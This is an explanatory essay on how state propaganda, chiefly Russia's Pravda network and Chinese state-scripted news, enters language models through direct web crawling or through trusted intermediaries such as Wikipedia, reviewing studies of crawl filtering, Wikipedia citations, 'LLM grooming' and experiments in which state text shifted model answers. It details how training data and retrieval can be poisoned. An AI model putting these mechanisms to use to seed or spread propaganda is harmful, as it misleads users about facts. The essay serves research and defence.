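# Trusted intermediaries and direct crawling as routes for propaganda into AI models

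## How web text reaches a chatbot's answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict text. Much of that collection comes from the public web, and most chatbots can also search the web when answering. A government that spreads propaganda online may therefore influence what a chatbot tells people who have never visited a propaganda site.

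Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers directly, when a crawler or a live search picks it up from the site that published it. It can also pass through a trusted intermediary, meaning a site with a good reputation, such as Wikipedia or an established newspaper, that repeats, cites or links to it. For example, suppose a propaganda site publishes a false story that the mayor of a small Baltic port has secretly sold the town's ambulances to the Ukrainian army. A crawler could copy the story directly from that site, or a volunteer editor could add the claim to the town's Wikipedia article, citing the propaganda page, and the crawler could copy it from there.

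### From the crawl to the training mix

A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many start from Common Crawl, a public archive. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report cited on Common Crawl's blog, 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of the archive.

Common Crawl takes only a sample of each site. The size of the sample depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when fewer links separate the site from the rest of the web, as the engineer Sebastian Nagel explained in reply to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, a thread on the archive's mailing list. Nagel had earlier told Hugo (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that the page addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, the lists that sites publish of their own pages. So the ambulance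 story has a better chance of entering the archive if well-connected sites link to the domain that carries it. A newspaper that links to the story to dispute it may also improve that chance, since the score doesn't depend on why a link is there, and to that extent the two routes overlap.

A page's design also affects whether a crawler captures its text. *Pravda in the pipeline*, a 2026 audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the archive saved pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China group of websites, without their articles. The pages load articles by script, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts.

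Developers then clean the crawled text. *OLMo* (2024), which documents an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the steps in order: filtering by language, quality and content, then deduplication, then mixing. Developers commonly discard more than nine-tenths of the raw crawl. A quality classifier, a small program that scores pages by how closely they resemble chosen examples, may drop the ambulance story if the propaganda site ran it in clumsy machine translation. The Wikipedia version, in encyclopedic prose, will probably pass. But this kind of classifier measures style and doesn't check facts, so a well-written lie on a propaganda site can also pass.

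Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same text. If forty sites carry the ambulance story word for word, perhaps one copy remains. Translations and rewordings of the story can get through, because the program compares strings of words and theirs are different.

The developer then decides on the training mix, meaning which sources to use and what share of the training text each will supply. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a later model from the same institute in unusual detail. Its developers started with 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or part of one) and made a mix of about 6 trillion, leaving some text out and repeating text that had scored well for quality. Repeating text in this way is called upweighting. This is the first stage at which one copy of the ambulance story can count for more than another. If the developer includes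 three copies of Wikipedia, the model trains on the Wikipedia version three times.

### Training and retrieval

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model works through the mix and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to predict each next token a little better. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage. The ambulance story changes the weights slightly, and reading one page once may change them too little for anyone to notice. The model doesn't store the story as a separate entry that an engineer could later look up and delete.

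The model next goes through midtraining on a smaller, more selective collection of data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, drawn from their best pretraining text and material on mathematics, code and general knowledge. A page from an obscure propaganda site has little chance of being included at this stage, while a Wikipedia article is much more likely to be. The model then goes through post-training, where it learns from examples and feedback how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The ambulance story would hardly feature in that data, though a developer can use this stage to teach the model some caution about doubtful claims.

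Retrieval happens later still, when somebody asks a question. The chatbot runs a search, fetches some pages and composes an answer from them. If a user asks about the Baltic town's ambulances, the search may return the propaganda page, the Wikipedia article, or both. When mainstream outlets have written nothing on a subject, the chatbot retrieves the sites that do cover it, and propagandists can set up sites for that purpose, according to *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). Links also affect retrieval, as they do crawling. *Link by link* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust and relevance even when the page that contains it refutes the page it points to.

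Defending retrieval is a very different problem from defending training. For retrieval, a company can put a propaganda domain on a blocklist and stop fetching its pages the same day, and GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites attributed to hostile states. Such a list needs upkeep because operators change addresses. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) gives an example from EU sanctions, where several internet providers block rt.com, the site of the Russian state broadcaster RT, but leave a mirror at another address accessible. Even an up-to-date blocklist does nothing about a Wikipedia article that repeats a propaganda site's story, and no developer is likely to block Wikipedia.

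Text learned in training is harder to deal with. DFRLab argues that the only fix is to retrain the model from the start. According to Ettinger and colleagues, training a model much smaller than the leading commercial ones takes about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which costs $2.75 million at market rates. Retraining is probably not the only fix, because a developer who knows of a particular false claim can train the model further to reject it, or rely on retrieved pages to correct it. Developers also replace their models often and can start each new one from cleaner data, but none of these measures helps with claims that nobody has noticed.

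### The Pravda network

Much of the debate concerns one operation, the Pravda network. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government service that watches for foreign digital interference, identified 193 websites with common infrastructure and similar layouts. The oldest dated from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In June 2023, five more began to publish in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. The network's usual name comes from these five sites, which had "pravda", Russian for "truth", in their addresses. It has no connection with the Russian media outlets called Pravda.

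Evidence links the Pravda network's sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found TigerWeb's logo on early versions of the sites. It also found that several of the sites used the same advertising code as TigerWeb's own page. TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had been involved in a Crimean news aggregator as early as 2011. The European Union sanctioned both the company and Shevchenko in July 2025, but the sites continued publishing.

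All the network's articles come from elsewhere. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translates them and distributes them across the sites, with little sign that anyone checks them. VIGINUM found a French article in which the surname of the then foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, appeared as "The Column". DFRLab reports that by March 2026 the five largest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT.

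In February 2026, for example, the website of Radio Prima, a Belgian local station that mostly covers entertainment, ran a short item about a phone call in which President Zelenskyy supposedly told the Belgian prime minister that the front was in a catastrophic state. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported such a call, and DFRLab concludes that it probably never happened. Twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels carried the claim on 3 February, in at least ten languages between them.

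*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), published by CheckFirst, gives the most recent figures on the network's size. Between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, the company collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, and it now finds around 18,000 new ones a day. The main English-language site accounts for 2.4 million. Other counts of the sites are higher, up to DFRLab's figure of more than 150, possibly in part because old addresses redirect to new ones. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, listed 182 addresses that led to 97 distinct sites.

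An older estimate of 3.6 million articles a year still circulates. American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) based it on two days' output from ten sites early in 2025. The researchers thought the estimate was too low because the sample had missed some of the busiest sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* then gave it as the total for 2024. CheckFirst's count of 6.8 million for 2025 suggests that the researchers were right that the estimate was too low. But the same dataset has only about 3 million articles for the whole period from June 2023 to the end of 2024, so 3.6 million looks too high for 2024 alone. The number of articles is also larger than the number of separate stories, since the Zelenskyy item alone produced at least twenty articles.

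The network seems to have very few readers for the amount it publishes, even by the higher of two sets of figures. VIGINUM put the average traffic of the five western-facing sites at about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, ranging from 10,700 for the French site to 55,000 for the Spanish one. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* cites much lower numbers from the analytics company SimilarWeb, with 955 unique visitors a month for pravda-en.com and 1,006 for the network's site about NATO. The first figure may understate the English audience, since pravda-en.com is an old address that redirects elsewhere.

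The sites are more successful at reaching automated systems than human readers. In VIGINUM's tests, pravda-fr.com ranked far from the top of Google for broad searches such as "Russia War", but first for narrow searches tied to current events. Wikipedia editors have also cited the sites. In December 2023, somebody added two pravda-fr.com pages as sources to a day-old French Wikipedia article about a naval operation in the Red Sea. Both pages were copies of posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) later counted 1,907 such links across 44 language editions.

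### "LLM grooming"

The sites publish 18,000 articles a day but have almost no human readers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project judged that their most likely audience was search-engine crawlers and the programs that gather text for language models, because the sites have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for the technique (LLM is short for large language model). The term now commonly means publishing text in bulk so that models will absorb it in training or find it by search.

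The inference is reasonable but uncertain. The American Sunlight Project suggested other motives that could operate alongside this one, including saturation, in which publishing so much material makes news sites and online encyclopedias more likely to quote or link to it. It also noted that the western-facing sites appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But TigerWeb's aggregators began about a decade before that and used much the same automated copying, so the method cannot have been designed with chatbots in mind. The one statement of intent from Moscow comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda there. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", Axios reported. His remark is evidence that the idea was in circulation, but only weak evidence of TigerWeb's own intentions.

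### The question in two forms

The effect that matters for users, whatever the operators intended, is a chatbot presenting a false claim as true when it would otherwise have rejected it or never raised it. Whether trusted intermediaries or direct crawling causes more of this depends on what one holds constant when comparing them.

One way to compare the two routes is to hold effort constant and ask whether a propagandist with a week to spend would change more answers by planting claims in Wikipedia and the press or by publishing more pages directly. Comparing one document from each route will not settle this, because a Wikipedia edit takes a person some time and another editor may undo it within the hour, while the Pravda network's software adds another thousand articles with almost no effort.

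The two routes can also be compared by how many answers existing propaganda has changed through each. Each route's total is the number of documents that get through multiplied by their average effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one Wikipedia citation changes as many answers as 500 propaganda articles that end up in training data. There are roughly 1,900 such citations, so direct crawling would need to bring in about 950,000 articles to match them. The network has published fifteen times that many, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many end up in training data. An additional hour of a propagandist's work could therefore change far more answers through Wikipedia even if most of the existing damage comes from direct crawling, or the reverse could be true. Both totals could also be small.

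## The view that trusted intermediaries do more harm

The Pravda network's own sites have hardly any readers, but Wikipedia has many, and AI developers train their models on it. Châtelet argued in *Exposing Pravda* (2025) that Russian stories reach an audience by "posing as authoritative sources on Wikipedia", and that chatbots trained on the encyclopedia then repeat them to Western users. CheckFirst, in *“Pravda” Network*, describes Wikipedia as a primary source for ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots and wants the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts it, to act. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, similarly warns that coordinated edits to articles on Estonian history can shape how later AI systems recount it. ISD is concerned that newspapers and other websites make the network more visible and lend it legitimacy by linking to it.

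None of these groups has measured one route against the other, and DFRLab also treats direct crawling as a serious danger. The claim that trusted intermediaries do more harm therefore goes beyond the groups' published findings. It rests on their evidence that reputable sites pick up the network's material and on an argument about how much more such sites count in training.

### Links on Wikipedia and X

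For their March 2025 study, DFRLab and CheckFirst used Wikipedia's API to search for links to the network's domains. They found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages, leading to 162 of the network's websites. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together nearly four-fifths of the total. English was third with 133. French had 28, as did Bashkir, a minority language of Russia, and German had 19. Editors had been adding the links much faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

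These figures are weak evidence of how much propaganda Wikipedia contains, because an article can link to one of the network's sites without repeating a false claim. The researchers used a language model to sort the articles by subject, but they did not report how many of the cited claims were false. The domain with the most links was crimea-news.com, the earliest of the network's sites, and many of the articles were biographies or chronologies of the war. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, the articles often listed Russian military losses and used words such as "invasion". A Ukrainian editor who cites a Crimean news site for the death of a Russian officer probably does little to help the Kremlin.

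DFRLab also noticed that the same biographies cited the network in several languages, and took this as a sign of coordination. That may be right, but volunteers often translate articles from one edition to another and keep the footnotes, which would produce the same pattern.

There is better evidence that pro-Russian editors have changed the wording of Wikipedia articles. Euromaidan Press' *A network of shadowy editors promoted Russian narratives about Ukraine war* (2022) describes an analysis of 86 editors whom Wikipedia had blocked for breaking its rules. These editors made pro-Western accounts sound less objective and pro-Kremlin accounts more so, and added Kremlin quotations and press releases to the text. Edits like these could influence a model even if it never saw a footnote. But the analysis covers only editors whom Wikipedia caught, and it predates the Pravda network's expansion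 into Western languages.

DFRLab and CheckFirst searched the public data on X's Community Notes, the short corrections that users write and rate, and found 153 notes linking to the network between late 2023 and early 2025. About 95 were in English, 35 in Russian and 20 in French. Most were rebuttals. About 110 gave evidence against a claim, and about 70 called something fake or fabricated. The notes are a poor example of a trusted source endorsing propaganda, although a rebuttal may help spread the claim it rebuts.

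The researchers then tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini would warn users about material from the network. None did, even though some of the sources they listed led to reports exposing the network. Gemini also repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected an initiative on military aid to Kyiv for 2025. The test was a reasonable check on whether the chatbots recognised the network, but it didn't measure any effect of the Wikipedia links, which would have required comparing answers from models trained with and without the affected articles. The chatbots also displayed material from news-pravda.com itself, so the test is better evidence of direct retrieval than of material reaching them through Wikipedia.

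### Links from other websites

In its study of the rest of the web, ISD found 919 sites outside the network with at least one link to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts then read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. Of these pages, 81% treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Another 11% mentioned that the material was Russian without further comment, and only 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. In the remaining 5%, the link was somewhere peripheral, such as a comment section.

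Thirty-four of the sites that treated the network as credible receive more than a million visits a month, including *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. *The Washington Post* and *Newsweek* were among the sites that noted the Russian origin without further comment. A quality filter would keep publications like these, and a chatbot would probably cite them readily.

They are not typical of the sample, however. More than three-quarters of the pages came from commentary sites, a category that runs from *Jacobin* and the *National Interest* to the Gateway Pundit and personal blogs. Another 5% came from sites tied to the Russian state, such as RT. News organisations, fact-checkers, universities and non-profits supplied just under a fifth, or fewer than about 60 pages. A personal blog that links to the Pravda network is an intermediary, but there is no reason to think that a developer or a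 search engine treats it as very trustworthy.

ISD's 81% figure also measures how pages treated their source, not how many repeated something false. The network copies everything from fabrications to routine agency reports, so a journalist could link to one of its sites for an accurate quotation from a Russian official, and ISD would count the link as "legitimizing". ISD does say that many pages about Russia and Ukraine echoed pro-Russian narratives from the articles they linked to, including criticism of the Ukrainian government and Western aid. Some of that is opinion, which a chatbot can report without getting any fact wrong.

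On average, pages that exposed the network drew more than ten times as much engagement on social media as pages that treated it as credible. ISD concludes that the exposés were less popular, but it compares total engagement for groups of very different sizes. About 245 pages that treated the network as credible drew more than 22,000 engagements, while about nine exposés drew roughly 9,500.

### Why a few passages might outweigh many

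The network has published thousands of articles for every link to it on Wikipedia, so this view needs each trusted passage to count for far more than each propaganda article. A rough way to compare them is to multiply four factors:

weight of a claim = passages carrying it × share that survives filtering × times each is repeated in training × credence the model gives to each

Credence here means how far one reading of a passage shifts the model towards the claim, given where the passage appears. The same calculation applies to passages that contradict the claim, and the model becomes likely to repeat the claim as true when the weight in favour is well above the weight against. Training doesn't literally add up weights like this, but the formula separates the points on which people disagree.

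Suppose the false story about the Baltic mayor and the ambulances appears in 2,000 articles on propaganda sites and in four language editions of Wikipedia. All the numbers are invented. Filters and deduplication leave 2% of the propaganda articles and all four Wikipedia passages, and the developer repeats Wikipedia three times.

| Route | Passages | Share surviving | Repetitions | Weight before credence |
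|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sites | 2,000 | 2% | 1 | 40 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 100% | 3 | 12 |

Each Wikipedia passage has a weight of 3 and each propaganda article an average weight of 0.02, so planting one more Wikipedia passage would add as much weight as publishing 150 more articles. But the propaganda sites still have the larger total. For Wikipedia's total to exceed theirs, the model would have to give its passages more than 3.3 times as much credence. If filters removed all but 0.5% of the propaganda articles, the propaganda sites' total would fall to 10, and Wikipedia's would be larger even without extra credence.

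People who hold this view expect the later factors to make up for the small number of passages. Filtering and repetition tend to favour Wikipedia, though to different degrees. Credence is the hardest factor to judge, because a model might learn to rely on encyclopedic text in general or might be influenced only by how often a claim appears in its training data.

Editing Wikipedia can also remove accurate text, whereas adding an article to a propaganda site leaves everyone else's text unchanged. A Wikipedia article on a small town usually gives one account of an event, so an editor who inserts a false version may delete the true one. This matters most for obscure subjects, where the Wikipedia article may be one of the few reliable pages. On a subject such as the invasion of Ukraine, a few altered sentences are unlikely to change much, because a model will have been trained on a great many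 passages that contradict the Kremlin's account.

DFRLab's 2026 audit offers some evidence that volume alone is not enough to get propaganda into a model. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model not trained as a chatbot, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could supply the rest. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of the content the researchers tried. It did reproduce, almost word for word, a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

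A press release circulates through distribution services and many other sites, which fits the idea that intermediaries help. But the model could also recite a 2023 article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine from RT, a propaganda outlet publishing under its own name. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times, so whether the model can recite a text may depend more on how often the text was repeated than on its source's reputation. Reciting an article also doesn't show that the model would present its claims as true, and a model can absorb a claim from text that it can't recite.

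### How the source label disappears

An intermediary also hides where a claim came from. The Pravda network already does this for Russian state media. DFRLab describes the network's sites as laundering content from sanctioned outlets, so someone reading an RT story on a Pravda site may not see RT's address. If a Wikipedia editor then paraphrases the story, the Pravda address moves to a footnote. Tools that convert Wikipedia articles to plain text for training commonly drop footnotes, which leaves the claim looking like any other sentence from a reputable encyclopedia.

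A blocklist of propaganda domains can't catch propaganda that a trusted intermediary repeats, whether a developer applies the list to a crawl or to live search. Filtering by domain is therefore likely to reduce direct exposure much more than exposure through intermediaries. If developers become good at it, intermediaries could cause most of the remaining harm, even if they cause little today.

The label can sometimes be recovered. While the footnote is still in the article, a developer can search Wikipedia for links to listed domains, as DFRLab and CheckFirst did, and remove the affected passages before training. But this search will miss a claim that a newspaper took from a Pravda site if Wikipedia cites the newspaper instead.

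Some Russian operators appear to think that a reference-work format is useful. Bloomberg obtained 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the files include plans for Wikipedia-style sites intended to influence search engines and chatbots. A German project claimed to have created 200,000 web pages, and its targets included editing 100 articles a month and "training" six AI platforms. Another proposal, dated two months before Armenia's June 2026 election, was for a clone of Wikipedia with Russia-friendly passages inserted into its most-read pages.

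The files show what the company wanted to do, or at least what it was offering clients, who presumably found AI appealing. They don't show that any chatbot changed its answers. A clone also looks like Wikipedia but lacks its reputation and inbound links, which supporters of this view consider important. If the operators could easily have planted the same passages in Wikipedia itself, they might not have built a copy.

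### How quickly Wikipedia removes bad sources

One reason to build a copy of Wikipedia is that Wikipedia's editors restrict some sources and remove links to them. English Wikipedia publishes ratings of frequently discussed sources. Editors can deprecate a source, which discourages its use and triggers a warning to anyone who tries to cite it. They can also blacklist it, in which case the software refuses any edit that contains a link to the site, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. In December 2019, one editor proposed action against a group of disinformation sites that included the pro-Kremlin sites southfront.org and news-front.info. Other editors agreed and then removed most of the existing links, according to European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*.

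In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) compared references to deprecated and blacklisted sites in the year before and the year after each site's listing. The median time before an editor removed a reference fell from 146 days to 45. The share of English articles citing at least one of these sites fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in March 2022. Faster removal should reduce what reaches a model, because developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia. If editors add bad links at a steady rate and remove them three times as fast, a snapshot will have about a third as many.

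However, the 45-day figure covers only sites that editors had already identified as bad, and it excludes references that nobody has removed. Correction takes much longer when a source loses its standing after being cited. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) gives median correction times of 2,720 days for retracted papers in the life sciences and 1,846 days in the health sciences. Those citations may not have been planted, but they show how long a bad reference can last when no editor has a reason to recheck it. Old links to crimea-news.com, added before VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024, may have gone unchecked in the same way.

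The evidence of fast removal also comes from English Wikipedia, which had only 7% of the Pravda links. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found in May 2023 that just twelve editions had a list of rated sources, and only six kept theirs up to date. The English list covered 1,156 domains and the Russian one 60. Ukrainian Wikipedia, which had the second-highest number of Pravda links, was not among the twelve.

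Other language editions can therefore still cite sites that English editors have banned. Lenta.ru, one of the Pravda network's five largest sources, was on the English blacklist but was often cited on Russian and Armenian Wikipedia. *In the media* (2022), from Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, reports on a count that found pro-Kremlin sites cited in 136 articles on Russian Wikipedia, 70 on Arabic and 52 on Spanish after the English ban. Translation can also carry bad references into editions with few people to check them. Of the Uzbek articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted site, 73% had begun as translations, compared with under 5% in large editions such as German and Japanese.

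Patient editors can also get past English Wikipedia's defences without using a banned source. In an opinion piece for The Signpost (2025), an editor called Smallbones wrote that Wikipedia catches most mistakes quickly but could use help against intelligence agencies. The example was the article on international recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia recognised in 2008. Smallbones suspects that Russian propagandists wrote most of it. Twenty accounts that Wikipedia later blocked as sockpuppets (false identities run by someone with another account) had worked on the article, and it had appeared on the main page five times. Smallbones mainly complained that a mass of misleading detail buried the simple fact that very few countries recognise the two regions. A blacklist can't catch this kind of distortion, and a fact-checker might find no single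 sentence to correct.

Wikimedia also keeps a global blacklist that can block new links to a site in every language edition at once. Blocking new links would not remove sentences already in articles, and an editor who deletes a bad footnote may leave the sentence it supported. Nobody seems to have published figures on how long links to the Pravda network stay up, or on how often editors remove the text along with the link.

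## The view that directly crawled text matters more

People who think direct crawling does more harm point to the difference in volume. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the Pravda network on Wikipedia, about a tenth of what the network publishes in a single day. They expect a model to learn most from what appears most often in its training data, and governments can publish large amounts of text and make it free to access.

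The most detailed evidence is in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six studies of how Chinese state news gets into training data and how it may affect models' answers. The studies were not designed to compare propaganda on Wikipedia with propaganda from direct crawling, and some of the results fit neither route well.

### Chinese state news in a training collection

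Waight and colleagues studied what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, whichever outlet prints it. Their first collection held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central authorities, including some printed in commercial newspapers. Their second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and shows users approved news.

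They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training collection made from Common Crawl, whose Chinese part has about 189 million documents. Their method compares sequences of five consecutive words. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the score for a pair of documents is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

The score runs from 0 for two documents with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones, and the researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. At that threshold, two articles of 500 sequences each would need to share 100. A web page of 2,000 sequences would need to share 200 with a 500-sequence article, so it could match by reproducing two-fifths of the article among other material. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. For pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying,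 from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

More than 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of the CulturaX training dataset, or 1.64%, share wording with state-coordinated news. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranges from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it is about the same as the overall rate.

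Only 0.04% of the Chinese documents came from Wikipedia's own address, while about 41 times as many matched state-coordinated news. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary by the researchers for general readers, highlights this ratio. But the ratio counts state text on any site and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own. Because CulturaX's developers removed duplicates, they may sometimes have kept another site's copy of a Wikipedia article and dropped the original. When the researchers matched Wikipedia by its wording as well, the ratio fell to about 12.

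A developer who included Wikipedia three times in the training data would cut the ratio from 12 to 4. On Chinese politics the ratio is probably higher, since most of Wikipedia is about other things. Wikipedia also appears in this comparison as the more independent source that might counteract the propaganda, not as a carrier of it. The ratio is therefore evidence that state text can swamp encyclopedic text, but it doesn't measure how much propaganda reaches models by each route.

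### Copies on unrelated sites

Most of the matching text did not come from government or news sites. Waight and colleagues checked the matched documents' web addresses against government domains and a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites. They found that 12.2% came from such sites, only somewhat more than the 7.64% for all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The true figure may be higher, because no list of news sites is complete.

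The study's supplementary information lists the ten domains with the most matches. Six belong to Party or state bodies, including the Xinhua news agency, the *People's Daily* and the Beijing committee of the Communist Party. A seventh is the news site of Sohu, an internet company. The other three belong to a biotechnology firm, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together, the ten account for about 21,000 documents, less than 1% of the matches. The rest come from a very large number of other sites.

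Most of the matches share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and many are pages that combine several unrelated items. Common Crawl copies newspapers that have to print the government's scripts, but Waight and colleagues think the matches more often come from standard official language that has spread across the Chinese internet. A company's page about a Party congress might match because it uses this language, even if nobody copied a particular article.

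This supports the argument from volume, but much of the text seems to have spread indirectly. That indirect spread is little evidence that trusted intermediaries do more harm, because a machine manufacturer's website is not a trusted source on politics and a developer has no reason to give it extra weight. Some of the text may also spread through reputable sites, since news outlets outside China sometimes quote scripted articles. Waight and colleagues mention this possibility but don't measure it.

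The finding also suggests that a blocklist would not solve the problem. A developer who dropped every government page and all 3,383 news sites would lose about one in thirteen Chinese documents and still keep nearly 88% of the matches.

### From training text to answers

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested what commercial models could recite to find out whether they had trained on similar text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news and 993 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted the phrase as memorised if correcting the model's continuation required edits amounting to less than 40% of its length.

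The five GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The comparison was demanding because the ordinary phrases included copyright notices and other boilerplate that appears on thousands of pages. The result is good evidence that the models had trained on this kind of text, though it doesn't show which sites the text came from.

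The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They further pretrained separate copies on scripted news, on other news from state-controlled papers on similar topics, or on ordinary web pages from CulturaX. After teaching each copy to follow instructions, they asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

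After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to China almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also moved the answers in China's favour, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on as many ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

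The experiment shows that state text can shift a model, and that scripted news does so more than Chinese text in general. It tells us less about normal training. The researchers trained the model on the scripted articles late and in a concentrated dose, and models tend to retain recent text better, so 6,400 is a poor guide to how many documents would change a belief in an ordinary training mix. The effect also weakened when the researchers gave the instructions in Chinese instead of English, and commercial developers presumably use some Chinese at that stage. The main result did hold when they repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

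If state text has influenced commercial models too, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to several models in both languages, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell the original language. For GPT-3.5's answers about China, nine research assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When an AI model judged instead, the figures for China were 84.0% for GPT-4o's answers and 88.2% for Claude Opus's. Questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results.

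The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The researchers asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, according to Reporters Without Borders, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or the local-language ones were more critical. The models in the paper are old, but Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

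This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues did rule out some alternative explanations. Questions about the United States and China generally didn't produce the same pattern, so the models weren't just more flattering about every government in those languages. The results also changed little when the comparison language was Spanish instead of English. But the comparison can't separate the effects of propaganda from those of censorship. If a government silences its critics, a model's training data will contain less criticism of that government, even if it includes no state news.

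The six studies are good evidence that state control of the media affects chatbots' answers. However, they measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it's true, and a chatbot can describe the Communist Party warmly without getting a fact wrong. The studies also concern text that the Chinese government produced mainly for its own citizens. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, so their results do not show how well a campaign designed for that purpose would work.

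### Text from state media's own sites

Text crawled directly from state outlets' own sites is easier to count. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media web addresses in FineWeb, another open training collection made from Common Crawl. They distinguished government-controlled outlets, such as RT, from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

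State media of both kinds supplied only about 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Russian outlets, all under government control, had 8.26 million English pages, more than any other country's except the United States. Many of these pages are repeats, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. The average English state-media article appears almost four times. Repetition can therefore give extra weight to directly crawled text, as it can to Wikipedia, even when no developer has chosen to upweight that text.

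The shares are much higher in some smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, and about three-fifths of those pages came from government-controlled outlets. A model has few other sources to learn from in these languages, so direct crawling probably matters more there than in English.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network's articles have also begun to enter training archives. DFRLab reports that the network's English site makes its articles easy to collect through its sitemap and its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Common Crawl held 37 of the English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

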